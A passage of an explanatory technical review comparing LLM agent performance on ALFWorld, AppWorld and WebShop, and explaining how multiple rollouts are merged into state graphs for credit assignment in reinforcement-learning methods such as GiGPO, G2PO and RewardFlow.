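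A shorter history can help a weaker model. Kang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to imitate GPT-4.1's attempts. The version given full histories solved 25.6% of the AppWorld tasks, and the version given shortened ones solved 33.9%. They attribute the improvement to fewer distractions. However, the second version had also trained on shortened histories, so the shorter prompts during the test may not explain the whole gain.

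Summaries save less money than you would expect from the token counts, because writing them takes additional model calls. In one of the paper's estimates, using a small model to summarize the history reduced the cost of a GPT-4.1 agent from 33 to 29 cents per task. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B as the agent, summaries increased the typical time per task from 73 to 88 seconds.

### Memories of earlier tasks

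Some harnesses also store records of earlier tasks and add the most relevant ones to the prompt. *The Trap of Trajectory* tested four such systems. The most successful, AriGraph, links its memories in a graph. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 51.9% to 86.2% in ALFWorld and from 29.7% to 83.5% in WebShop.

The same memories also made the agent more likely to follow misleading patterns. For example, records of heating tasks often mention a microwave, and an agent that reads them may go to the microwave just because the word appears. On ALFWorld tasks designed to trigger such mistakes, the share of reasoning that relied on the misleading pattern rose from 10.6% without memory to 52.7% with AriGraph, and in WebShop it rose from 14.3% to 63.8%. A single misleading record could also make the agent's decisions less accurate for several steps.

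## Which of the three is hardest, and for which agents?

Which environment is hardest depends on the agent. In the most direct comparison, models working only from a prompt did worst in WebShop. Small models trained on the tasks can do well in WebShop and still fail most AppWorld tasks, although better training changes that.

### The same models in all three

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues ran three models in the same harness, without training them on the tasks. Each model made ten attempts at 134 ALFWorld tasks in unseen rooms, AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks and 200 WebShop requests. They didn't use hidden reasoning, the private text many models can write before answering, so the models might do better with it.

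| Model | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | AppWorld success | AppWorld steps | WebShop success | WebShop steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.5% | 21.7 | 63.3% | 28.4 | 42.4% | 10.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.0% | 25.3 | 56.4% | 22.8 | 40.1% | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9% | 33.2 | 65.3% | 15.9 | 43.6% | 13.1 |

All three models had their lowest success rate in WebShop, where their episodes were shortest. Qwen and Gemma did best in ALFWorld, while GPT-5.4-mini did best in AppWorld.

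The gap between the best and worst of the three models was 27 percentage points in ALFWorld, nine in AppWorld and less than four in WebShop, so WebShop seems to be about equally hard for all three.

### What training changes

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models separately for each environment. They used a model with 7 billion parameters for ALFWorld and WebShop. Because AppWorld is difficult, they used one with 14 billion there.

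| Model | ALFWorld (7B) | WebShop (7B) | AppWorld (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 14.8% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Untrained, ReAct prompt | 31.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Trained | 96.9% | 78.3% | 27.6% |

This reverses the order of WebShop and AppWorld. The trained WebShop agent succeeded far more often than any of Ma and colleagues' models. The trained AppWorld agent had twice as many parameters but did much worse than all of those models.

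With other training methods, the gap between ALFWorld and WebShop can almost disappear. A 7-billion-parameter model in *UniOPSD* (2026) solved 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of WebShop tasks.

AppWorld gives a small model less to learn from. It has only about 90 usable training tasks, whereas WebShop has 10,587 training requests and ALFWorld has thousands of games. AppWorld's tasks also have less in common. ALFWorld has six kinds of chore, and a WebShop agent always searches, opens a product, selects options and buys, but an AppWorld agent has to work out a new program for each kind of request. The untrained 14B model also almost never succeeded, so many of its groups of eight attempts probably contained no success to reinforce.

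However, a model of this size can score higher than 27.6%. Wang and colleagues trained for only 50 rounds in AppWorld, half as many as in the other two environments, and allowed 30 steps per attempt. *Skill-HELIX 14B (v15.21)*, which started from the same Qwen2.5-14B model and learned from 504 worked examples, solved 51.2% of the normal test tasks. Its method also reuses functions that worked in an earlier variant of the same request.

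Pu and colleagues scored much higher with the newer Qwen3-14B. Their leaderboard entry solved 86.9% of the normal tasks and 67.6% of the challenge tasks. They trained with groups of 32 attempts. Under the lower step limit, repeating the training with groups of eight cut the success rate on normal tasks by 16.4 points, from 79.5% to about 63%. That is still more than twice Wang and colleagues' result, so group size can't explain the whole difference. The starting model probably matters a good deal, since Qwen3-14B already solved 22.8% of the normal tasks before training.

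After this training, AppWorld's normal tasks are no harder for a small model than WebShop's tasks. The reversal therefore depends on whether the model has had AppWorld training and on how well that training works.

### The newest models

The strongest general-purpose models now solve most AppWorld tasks without the researchers training them on those tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scores 93.5% on the normal tasks. *Position* tested five models on 50 of these tasks and found large differences: 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% for GPT-5, but 56% for Gemini 3 Flash, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

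Pu and colleagues collected results from papers and from AppWorld's public leaderboard, which they checked on August 31, 2026. The highest scores are 98.2% on the normal tasks and 98.3% on the challenge tasks, from HCL-GP, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. HCL-GP works on a scenario's tasks together and debugs its solutions during the test, so its scores aren't comparable with those of agents that attempt each task separately. Sonnet 4.5 solved 83.9% of the normal tasks with a ReAct harness, slightly less than the 14B model that Pu and colleagues trained.

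The same small model, Qwen3-14B, scores higher than some larger ones on normal and challenge tasks combined. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, a dataset of individual results from the leaderboard, it ranks first among eight models at 73.2%, and GPT-4.1 is second at 62.1%. The dataset doesn't include the Claude models.

Researchers seldom run the newest frontier models in ALFWorld and WebShop. In November 2026, *Depth Before Breadth* still used GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro to represent closed models. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed an ALFWorld task that required holding an object and switching on a lamp, in eight rounds of writing code and 81 seconds. One success can't establish a success rate, so it remains unclear which of the three environments is hardest for the best models of late 2026.

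### Why step counts can mislead

A high average number of steps can be a result of failure rather than its cause. In ALFWorld, an agent has no command for giving up or declaring that it has finished. If it doesn't reach the goal, it continues until the step limit. The average length of an episode is therefore

average length = s × L + (1 − s) × 50

where s is the success rate and L is the average length of a successful attempt. For GPT-5.4-mini, with an average of 33.2 steps and a success rate of 53.9%, L comes to about 19. For Qwen3.8-27B it is about 15, and for Gemma about 13. Most of the difference between the models' average lengths comes from how often they failed.

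Episodes in the other two environments can end early in failure. A WebShop agent can buy the wrong product after four steps, and an AppWorld agent can submit a wrong answer.

More steps help some AppWorld agents but don't make up for a lack of skill. When Pu and colleagues doubled the limit to 100 steps and allowed more text, the untrained Qwen3-14B solved 32.4% of the normal tasks, up from 22.8%. The trained version solved 79.5% with the lower limits.

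### Finding objects and changing them in ALFWorld

Every ALFWorld task involves finding an object, but some types also require the agent to clean, heat or cool it. Wang and colleagues' results for each type help to separate the difficulty of finding the object from the difficulty of these extra steps. The first three models in the table worked from a prompt, and the last is their trained 7B model.

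| Type | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 96.6% | 79.3% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Examine in light | 72.7% | 54.6% | 63.3% | 90.6% |
| Clean and place | 70.4% | 48.2% | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Heat and place | 0.0% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Cool and place | 70.4% | 29.6% | 26.6% | 98.8% |
| Pick two and place | 85.7% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 93.7% |
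| All | 71.9% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 96.9% |

"Pick and place" is the closest to a pure search task, because the agent only has to find an object and deliver it. The large models solved 79 to 97% of these tasks, so searching a room can't be their main problem. Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek also did better on tasks with two objects than on tasks with one object that needed cleaning, heating or cooling, although a second object usually means another search and trip.

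Qwen3.5 solved 70.4% of the cooling tasks and none of the heating tasks, even though the two have the same structure. The percentages for Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, 13 of them heating tasks. If Qwen3.5 had a 70% chance of solving each heating task, the probability of failing all 13 would be less than one in a million, so it must have repeated the same mistake. For example, it may have put the food into the microwave, as one would in a real kitchen, when ALFWorld expects the agent to keep holding it.

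The hardest type of task also varies between agents. Gemini did worst at cooling, whereas the versions of BUTLER trained on a single type did best at cooling and worst with two objects. The differences are small for Wang and colleagues' trained model, probably because training taught it the sequence of steps for each type, including exactly how to use the microwave.

### Combining functions in AppWorld

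AppWorld is hard mostly because the agent has to combine function calls. Trivedi, Khot and colleagues explain in *AppWorld* that they built it because earlier tests of tool use required only a simple sequence of calls. Their tasks require code with loops and conditions, which the agent writes in response to what it finds in the apps.

According to *TabAgent* (2026), solving a challenge task takes an average of 10.5 different functions and 46.8 calls. The longest solution makes 649 calls. A loop can make many of these calls without extra work for the agent, so the number of different functions is probably a better guide to difficulty.

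AppWorld's harder tasks are a particular problem for small models. The small model in *Skill-HELIX* solved 78.9% of the easy tasks, 58.3% of the medium ones and 20.6% of the hard ones. It roughly matched Kang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 agent with its full history on the easy tasks, but solved only about half as many of the hard ones.

Many failed attempts get most of the task right. In *Position*'s experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 passed an average of 79.4% of the unit tests per task but completed only 42% of the tasks. Some of the gap exists because an agent can pass some tests without doing anything, but one wrong filter can also make an otherwise correct program fail.

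Larger models solve more AppWorld tasks, but the gain is smaller than the difference in size might suggest. In *ProCredit* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters solved 17.8% of the normal tasks and 10.7% of the challenge tasks without further training. A model with 35 billion parameters, also without further training, solved 37.3% and 27.8%.

Small models are also unreliable on tasks they can solve. Before Pu and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-14B solved 32.4% of the normal tasks in an average run, but 58.9% at least once in four runs. The trained model solved 86.9% in the single run submitted to the leaderboard, so training also helped it solve tasks it had failed in all four earlier runs.

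### Searching and choosing in WebShop

A WebShop agent can fail because its search doesn't return a suitable product, or because it chooses the wrong one from the results. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues used a program they call the *choice oracle*, which has access to the hidden answers. It takes one search query, checks every product in the results with every combination of options, and buys whatever earns the highest reward.

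The table compares the oracle's success with that of the shoppers who used similar queries. The imitation agent picked at random from BART's five best queries, while the oracle used only the top one.

| Query | Shopper | Shopper's success | Oracle's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text of the request | Fixed rule | 9.6% | 85.4% |
| Written by BART | Imitation agent | 29.1% | 84.2% |
| The experts' last query | Human experts | 59.6% | 87.8% |

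Most failures happened after the search. If the experts had kept their own queries but made perfect choices afterwards, they would have avoided about 70% of their failures and raised their success rate by 28.2 points. The fixed rule's success rate would have risen by 75.8 points.

A single query can therefore take an agent to a success rate of about 84 to 88%, provided that it chooses perfectly. The wording of the query makes little difference. The oracle reached 85.6% with the experts' first queries, almost the same as with a copy of the request, and rewording added only about two points. The experts searched just once in three quarters of their episodes.

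In many of these successes, the oracle bought a different product from the one the worker described. With the full request as the query, the described product was missing from the search results more than half the time, so the oracle must have earned the full reward with another product on at least a third of the requests.

The oracle's score somewhat overstates how much better a careful shopper could do, because the oracle can take thousands of steps and exploit errors in the reward. It also examines all 50 results, whereas an agent may look only at the first few. That may explain why poor search results were the most common cause of failure in *LASER*'s small sample.

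The experts outperformed the imitation agent most at choosing product options, matching 73.9% of those requested, compared with the agent's 45.2%. An agent that finds the right shoes still has to notice that it must select a size and colour, and work out which of the seller's labels fit the request.

### Why the shortest task can have the lowest success rate

A WebShop purchase succeeds only if it meets every condition in the request. Suppose a request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, and an agent meets each condition 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, close to the success rates that Ma and colleagues measured. Each purchase could take five or six steps, and most would meet at least three of the four conditions.

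WebShop also gives the agent no warning before it buys the wrong product. An ALFWorld game ends as soon as the goal is met, so if the game is still running, the agent can tell that it hasn't finished and keep trying. In WebShop, the agent has to judge whether a product is good enough before clicking "Buy", which ends the episode. A mistake that would add steps in ALFWorld therefore ends a WebShop episode early, as a failure.

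Ma and colleagues found WebShop requests that a model failed all ten times while making much the same choices. Running the model again is unlikely to help here. The model may be misreading the request the same way each time, or the reward function may be giving low scores to purchases that a person would accept.

Some agents have the opposite problem and don't buy in time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which had a limit of 15 steps, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded on 17.2% of WebShop tasks and had an average task score of 27.6. The fixed rule of buying the first result scored 45.6 in the 2022 tests. A model that bought something in every episode would be unlikely to score so much lower, so Qwen3.5 probably often ran out of steps while still looking. With the 30 steps that Ma and colleagues allowed, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 42.4% of the time.

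Training can correct both problems. From the rewards for thousands of purchases, an agent can learn how carefully to check options, which differences in wording do not lower the reward, and when to stop looking. The 7B model trained by Wang and colleagues succeeded on 78.3% of requests and the one trained in *UniOPSD* on 82.0%, not far below the oracle's success rate with one query.

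## How are several runs merged into one state graph?

The training methods behind these results have the model attempt each task several times. These runs often pass through the same situations, such as an open fridge or a particular product page, but the overlap is hard to see when the runs are kept separate. A *state graph* joins the runs where they meet. Its *nodes* are situations, and its *edges* are the actions that led from one situation to the next. If a failed run and a successful run share a node, the graph contains a path the failed run could have taken from there to success.

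### The procedure

Researchers build these graphs in much the same way, although they disagree about the details of steps 2 and 4:

1. **Collect several rollouts of one task.** All of them start from the same state. Feng and colleagues, who developed RewardFlow, and Wang and colleagues use eight runs per task in ALFWorld and WebShop, and Ma and colleagues use ten.
2. **Compute a node key for every moment.** The *node key* is the text or set of features that decides whether two moments count as the same situation.
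3. **Merge equal keys.** Moments with the same key become one node, whichever run and step they come from.
4. **Remove or loop invalid actions.** An action that had no effect either stays out of the graph or becomes an edge from a node back to itself.
5. **Add the edges.** Each remaining action becomes an arrow from the node before it to the node after it, with the action as its label.
6. **Mark the successful ends.** Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, mark failed ends as well, with a 0 for failure and a 1 for success.

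In symbols, let f(s) be the node for moment s. The set of edges is then

E = {(f(sₜ), aₜ, f(sₜ₊₁))}, taken over all valid steps of all runs.

Every edge stands for a step that some run took. A path of several edges can still be one that no single run followed, because its edges may come from different runs.

The procedure is fast and needs no further model calls. In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld training, building the graph and doing the calculations on it took about one second per training round, or 0.4% of the total time.

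### Two runs that meet at a stove burner

Feng and colleagues list the nodes and edges of a graph built from three ALFWorld runs, in which the goal was to clean a kettle and put it on a shelf. The two simplified runs below use only edges from that graph. Each arrow is one command.

- **Run A, a success:** start → coffee machine → countertop 1 → **stove burner 1** → countertop 2 → kettle in hand → sink → kettle clean → shelf 1 → goal
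- **Run B, a failure:** start → dining table → **stove burner 1** → closed fridge → open fridge, where the run hits its step limit

Both runs reach stove burner 1 with empty hands and find nothing on it, so the two moments have the same key, even though run A arrives on its third command and run B on its second. The runs contain 15 moments in total. They share the start and the burner, which leaves 13 nodes, and their 13 commands give 13 edges.

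The merged graph contains a route that neither run took. It follows run B to the burner in two commands and then run A to the goal in six, for a total of eight, one fewer than run A needed. Run B therefore began well but then went to the fridge by mistake, instead of to countertop 2.

The graph is missing an even faster solution, going straight to countertop 2 from the start and finishing in six commands, because the agent didn't try it in either run. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that if every merge is correct, the distance from a node to success is never shorter in the graph than in the environment, and the two distances are equal once the runs include a shortest route.

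More runs fill in more gaps, but rare steps can easily stay missing. A step that occurs in one run out of ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of not appearing in any of eight independent runs.

### Merging too much

The rule about distances holds only if moments that share a node are equivalent in a precise sense. The same actions must be available in both, and if one is the end of an episode, the other must be an end with the same outcome. Each action must also be able to lead to the same set of next nodes:

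f(s) = f(u) ⟹ next(s, a) = next(u, a) for every available action a

ALFWorld's replies don't meet this condition on their own, because later replies may not mention that the agent has washed an object. Suppose one run brings a clean apple to the dining table and wins by putting it down, while another arrives at the same table with a dirty apple. If the key contains only the reply, both arrivals become one node. In the graph, the agent with the dirty apple seems to be one command from success, although it still has to wash the apple at the sink and come back.

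Feng and colleagues prevent this by adding to each node what the agent is carrying and whether it has cleaned, heated or cooled the object. For tasks with two objects, they also add whether the agent has already delivered the first. In the kettle graph, shelf 1 therefore appears as two nodes, one where the agent is holding the clean kettle and one where its hands are empty.

An example from Wang and colleagues, who use the reply alone, shows this error. The task is to cool a bowl and put it in the microwave. At one node the agent has just put a cup into the microwave, and at the next it stands at an open, empty fridge. They present this move as a large step forward because the agent has found the tool for cooling. But an ALFWorld agent can carry only one object, so an agent that has just put down a cup arrives at the fridge with nothing to cool. An agent holding the bowl would get the same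 reply there, so the node may look promising mainly because of runs that arrived with the bowl.

Even a more detailed key can leave something out. In the kettle graph, the command "go to fridge 1" leads from countertop 1 to two different nodes, one with the fridge closed and one with it open. ALFWorld is deterministic, so the countertop node must combine moments before and after an agent opened the fridge. This breaks the condition above, but the effect is small because an agent that finds the fridge closed has to use only one more command. In any deterministic environment, an action with two different results from the same node suggests that the key is missing something.

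### Merging too little

The opposite error is to keep equivalent moments apart. If the keys are too specific, the rollouts share only their starting node and the graph is little more than separate chains. Using the agent's entire history as the key would best prevent wrong merges, but once two runs differed in a single command, they could never share a node again. Feng and colleagues use such a key for mathematics problems that a model solves with Python, so runs there share nodes only while their histories are identical.

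The kettle graph also contains missed merges. One agent opens the fridge, and another arrives when it is already open. Both have empty hands and see the same apple, bowl, cup, egg, plate and potato. The replies they get start differently, with "You open the fridge 1" and "You arrive at fridge 1", so the graph has two nodes for the same situation.

Ma and colleagues show a similar split in a graph of ten successful runs of a task to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began with "look", which changes nothing in the room but returns new text and so creates a new node. The other five went directly to countertop 1. All ten converged at countertop 2 and took the same actions from there. Merging still reduced 60 actions to 11 nodes and 14 edges.

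### What goes into a node key

| Environment | Feng and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Reply, inventory, status of the object, earlier placements | Reply, location, held object and its status, admissible commands, history of moved objects | Reply |
| WebShop | Page and selected options | Page, product, view and selected options, plus the product pages and sections opened so far | Page |
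| AppWorld | Not used | Successful calls that changed data, plus read calls that returned an answer | Output or error message |

In WebShop, the key has to include the selected options because they affect the reward, even though the agent stays on the same product page when it selects them.

Ma and colleagues' key also includes the pages an agent has opened. Reading a description changes what the agent knows, but not the shop or the reward for a given purchase. Ma and colleagues want to compare the decisions that an agent makes in the same position, so they need to separate moments when it has read the description from moments when it hasn't. Feng and colleagues want to know how far each situation is from success, and the state of the shop is enough for that.

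For AppWorld, Ma and colleagues ignore the printed text. They use the benchmark's formal description of its functions to separate those that change data from those that only read it. The sequence of successful changes represents the contents of the database, and the answered read calls represent what the agent has found out. An agent that accepts three payment requests in one loop can therefore reach the same node as one that accepts them one at a time, if both have looked up the same information.

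This key records a sequence, so accepting the same three requests in a different order gives a different key, even if the accounts end up the same. It also leaves out the names of Python variables. If one run stored its songs as `songs` and another as `tracks`, a line from the first run that uses `songs` would fail in the second, although both runs are at the same node.

Writing keys by hand takes knowledge of the environment, so Feng and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They gave GPT-5.6 recorded ALFWorld runs, but not the handwritten program, and had it write its own program for computing keys. They then built graphs from 128 other runs with both versions and compared the rewards that RewardFlow calculated for each action. Most actions get no reward under either version. Among the rest, the model's keys gave exactly the same reward as the handwritten ones 77.7% of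 the time. Using the plain replies as keys did so only 34.1% of the time, so the choice of key changes most of these rewards. But agreement with the handwritten keys doesn't prove that a reward is right, because those keys also merge the moments before and after the agent opens the fridge.

### Actions that do nothing

ALFWorld's reply to a failed command, "Nothing happens", makes a particularly bad node key. One run may get it on its first step and another just before winning. Merging both moments into one node would create a shortcut from the beginning of the task almost to the end.

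Feng and colleagues therefore leave these replies out of the graph. The room hasn't changed, so they can treat the agent as still being where it was before the failed command without losing information. The failed actions stay in the training data, so the model can still learn to avoid them.

An invalid click in WebShop that leaves the agent on the same page becomes a loop from that page's node to itself, because the key doesn't change. A loop never shortens a route, so the researchers can leave it in the graph.

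AppWorld's error messages are more specific, so they are less likely to join unrelated moments. But some programs change data before they fail, so dropping every failed program would sometimes remove a real change from the graph. Ma and colleagues' key should avoid this problem because it counts individual successful calls.

Filtering excludes the most moments early in training. When Feng and colleagues started training Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld, 41.0% of its actions were invalid, and filtering excluded 33.1% of the moments in its runs. After 50 training rounds, the model produced almost no invalid actions.

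### How often runs overlap

Merging runs into a graph adds information only where the runs share a state. In Wang and colleagues' training, the average node in ALFWorld and WebShop combined about five steps. Only 8.1% of steps in ALFWorld and 11.9% in WebShop were not merged with any other step. These figures come from matching plain text, so some of the overlap in ALFWorld is probably due to wrong merges like the one at the fridge.

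Runs overlap much less in AppWorld, where Wang and colleagues report an average group size of 2.01 and about 155 nodes per task. These two numbers are not quite consistent, because eight runs of at most 30 steps contain at most 240 steps, or about 1.5 per node. The figure of 2.01 may be an average over steps, which gives more weight to large groups. Either way, most nodes must contain only one or two steps. The overlaps are probably concentrated in routine steps such as reading the documentation, since different runs can print the same page word for word.

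In Feng and colleagues' graphs, which use the more detailed keys, four ALFWorld runs by Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an average of 17.1 nodes and 28.8 edges per task, and eight runs gave 28.8 nodes and 55.9 edges. Each run after the fourth therefore added an average of only about three new situations (nodes) but seven new actions between situations (edges). Runs could last up to 25 steps, so the later ones mostly revisited known situations by new routes.

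WebShop's graphs had more nodes than ALFWorld's, 36.8 on average, but only 48.2 edges. That is 1.3 edges per node, compared with 1.9 for ALFWorld. A single chain has one edge fewer than it has nodes, so WebShop's graphs are closer to separate chains. This may be partly because the results page changes with the wording of the query, though runs with different queries can still reach the same state later if they open the same product.

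The amount of overlap also changes as the agent learns. During RewardFlow's ALFWorld training, the average graph grew from 24.1 nodes to 33.1 and then shrank to 19.9. It grew at first because the agent made fewer invalid moves and so visited more of the room. It presumably shrank later because the agent took more direct routes.

### Matching text that seldom repeats

Exact matching works only if the environment describes the same situation in the same words. Yao, Fu and colleagues recommend it when all the text comes from the environment in a fixed form. If the node also depends on text that a language model wrote, they recommend *similarity matching*, because a model often words the same thing slightly differently.

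The simplest kind of similarity matching compares characters. Wang and colleagues used it in their ALFWorld experiment with irrelevant sentences added as noise. They merged two observations if Python's SequenceMatcher gave them a similarity above 0.95. This tool calculates

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of characters in matching passages and T is the total number of characters in both texts. With the noise and similarity matching, the trained agent solved 95.3% of tasks. With clean text and exact matching, it solved 95.0%.

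The result doesn't show that the agent needed similarity matching, because Wang and colleagues didn't test exact matching on the noisy text. The 0.95 threshold is also a poor fit for ALFWorld's short replies. "You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed." has 49 characters, and the reply for cabinet 2 differs in only two of them. Their similarity is 2 × 47 / 98, or 0.96, so the two cabinets would merge even if only one held the object. But two copies of the same reply with different noise sentences could easily fall below 0.95 and stay separate. The agent's high score suggests that this training method can tolerate a lot of bad grouping.

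Another approach compares meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Feng and colleagues use this for agents that answer factual questions with a search engine. Different queries can bring up different passages about the same fact, so exact matches are rare. The program goes through the passages in order and adds each one to the first group whose representative has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. If there is no such group, the passage starts a new one and becomes its permanent representative.

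Comparing each passage with a fixed representative stops groups from drifting, which could happen if a passage had to resemble only the latest member. Members can still differ from each other. With a threshold of τ, two members on opposite sides of the representative can have a similarity as low as 2τ² − 1, which is 0.62 for τ = 0.90. The order of the passages also matters, since a different first passage can produce different groups.

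Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with five thresholds to see how much the choice affects the result:

| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on search tasks | 43.8% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 45.0% | 44.2% |

The differences are small and follow no clear pattern. At 1.00, only passages with essentially identical embeddings can merge, yet accuracy was almost the same as at the default of 0.90, so looser matching brought no visible benefit. Each question's graph came from only five runs of at most four steps, so there may have been little for any threshold to improve.

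A clustering algorithm can also find the groups without a fixed similarity threshold. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) use HDBSCAN, which finds regions where many points lie close together and does not need the number of groups to be set in advance. They embed each action and the environment's response, join the two vectors, and cluster all the steps from up to 50 runs of a task. A group needs at least five members. Steps that belong to no group go into a single outlier state, which risks the same problem as "Nothing happens", because these steps have only their unusualness in common.

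Gill and colleagues tested this method on customer service, function calling and simulated medical consultations, but not on ALFWorld, WebShop or AppWorld. It would probably work poorly on AppWorld with only eight runs per task. If most situations occur once or twice, few groups would reach five members and a large share of the steps would become outliers.

ALFWorld and WebShop don't need similarity matching, because ALFWorld builds its replies from templates and the same WebShop page always has the same text. AppWorld's text seldom repeats, but similarity matching is risky there because two nearly identical outputs can differ in a number that matters, such as the amount of a payment. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the function calls, which also doesn't require a threshold.

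### How much the node key matters

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B in ALFWorld with and without the two safeguards against wrong merges:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.5% |
| RewardFlow without the added features in the key | 53.9% |
| RewardFlow without filtering of invalid actions | 60.2% |
| Full RewardFlow | 75.5% |

The same model reached 59.4% when the researchers trained it only on the final outcome of each run, without the graph. A graph missing either safeguard was therefore no real improvement on no graph, and leaving out the added features may even have made training worse.

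This makes Wang and colleagues' result surprising, because they matched ALFWorld's plain replies and their agent still solved 95.0% of the tasks with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yao, Fu and colleagues, whose rule also calls for exact matching in ALFWorld, reached 97.4% with the same model and 98.4% with the 7B version.

Much of the gap comes from the training conditions. Feng and colleagues allowed only 25 steps per attempt in the experiment above, while Wang and colleagues allowed 50. With 50 steps and longer training, full RewardFlow reached 82.8%. The two papers' results also differ for the same method. Wang and colleagues report 86.7% for GiGPO with the 1.5B model, while Feng and colleagues got 74.2% even with the longer training. The difference between 95.0% and 75.5% therefore doesn't show which node key is better.

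The methods also use the graph differently, which probably explains why wrong merges hurt RewardFlow so much. RewardFlow values a node by its shortest route to success, so a single wrong merge can create a false shortcut. The other two methods average over what happened after the runs reached the node. Suppose ten runs arrive at the dining table, four with a clean apple and six with a dirty one, and only those with the clean apple succeed. If all ten share a node, averaging gives it a value of about 0.4. That is too low for the clean apple and too high for the dirty one, but it still reflects the six failures. Under the shortest-route rule, all ten seem to be one command from success.

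Another experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this explanation. They added RewardFlow's keys and filtering to GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation but doesn't connect situations into routes. Its success rate rose from 75.2% to 78.6%, a much smaller effect than the 15- and 22-point losses in RewardFlow. The evidence is indirect, since each GiGPO figure comes from a single training run and the training was longer than in the RewardFlow experiment. A direct test would remove the added features from a version of RewardFlow that averages. Feng and colleagues compared averaging with shortest routes in ALFWorld and got almost equal results (62.5% and 62.8%), but they apparently kept the full keys, which remove most of the false shortcuts.

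ALFWorld's wording also reduces the errors caused by exact matching. The replies to "take", "clean", "heat" and "cool" name the object and what the agent has just done to it, so the most important steps get distinct nodes even without added features. Different states get mixed up mainly when the agent then walks somewhere else. As training goes on, the agent also makes fewer invalid moves and presumably fewer mistakes such as carrying a dirty apple to the table, so there are fewer steps that could be merged wrongly.

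## What are state graphs used for, and do they help?

Researchers mostly use state graphs to train agents, because merged runs contain evidence about which actions brought an agent closer to success. They can also use a state graph to measure how consistently a finished agent behaves, without further training or a reward.

### The same blame for every action

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one WebShop task, which is to buy a particular kind of shirt in a given size. All eight reach the same page of search results. Five open the right shirt, and three of those select the right size, buy the shirt and succeed. The other two select the wrong size and fail. The remaining three attempts end in failure because the agent buys unsuitable products.

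GRPO compares only whole runs. With three successes out of eight, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so every action gets an advantage of +1.29 in a successful run and −0.77 in a failed one. In the two runs that chose the wrong size, GRPO penalizes opening the right shirt as much as choosing the wrong size. It rewards opening the right shirt in the three successful runs, so the model still learns to do so, but more slowly than it could.

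Such mismatches seem to be common. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, early in ALFWorld training, about 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress towards the goal and about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not.

A fair comparison needs several actions taken from the same situation. With a state graph, researchers can find these in the existing runs, wherever several runs passed through the same node. Yao, Fu and colleagues point out that comparing the same step number across runs, such as the fifth, is not a fair comparison because the runs may be in different places by then. Sampling seven extra continuations from every step would give comparable actions, but eight runs of 50 steps would require 2,800 continuations per task.

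### Four ways to give credit

Lang Feng and colleagues developed GiGPO. They are a different team from Xiao Feng and colleagues, who developed RewardFlow. GiGPO compares the actions that different runs took at the same node. It scores each action by how its own run ended, with a discount for each further step the run needed, and adds the result of the comparison to GRPO's whole-run advantage. On the shirt's page, GiGPO correctly scores the right size above the wrong one. But opening the shirt still gets a good score in three runs and a bad score in two, because the click's score depends on what happened later in the same run.

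The WebShop example in the GiGPO paper has a similar weakness. One run opens the second item on a results page, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another run clicks "Next Page" and fails. GiGPO ranks the first item above the second, and both above "Next Page". If the first run needs one more action to buy the item and each step is discounted by 0.9, the returns are 0.9 for the first item, 0.729 for the second and 0 for "Next Page". The corresponding advantages are about +0.91, +0.48 and −1.39. Opening the wrong item gets a positive advantage because the run later recovered.

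G2PO, the method of Wang and colleagues, first gives each node a value, which is the average outcome of all visits to it. Leaving out the discount, the results page in the shirt example has a value of 3/8, or 0.375, and the shirt's page has a value of 3/5, or 0.6. An action's credit depends on the change in value:

δ = V(next node) − V(current node)

Opening the right shirt scores 0.6 − 0.375 = +0.225 in all five runs, including the two that failed. Averaging also reduces the influence of luck. If the outcomes are independent, the average of five has one-fifth the variance of a single outcome.

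G2PO then compares each change with the alternatives at the same node and with all the other changes in the graph. The wider comparison gives more credit to a major step forward than to a slightly better choice among poor ones. In the earlier example, the agent's move to the empty fridge scores +0.55 against its local alternatives and +2.1 against the whole graph. A wrong merge probably inflated the fridge node's value, in which case the wider comparison made an undeserved reward larger.

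RewardFlow measures distance instead. It gives each node a *potential*,

Φ(node) = γ^d,

where d is the number of actions on the shortest observed route to success and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A node with no such route has a potential of 0. The reward for an action is the potential after it minus the potential before it.

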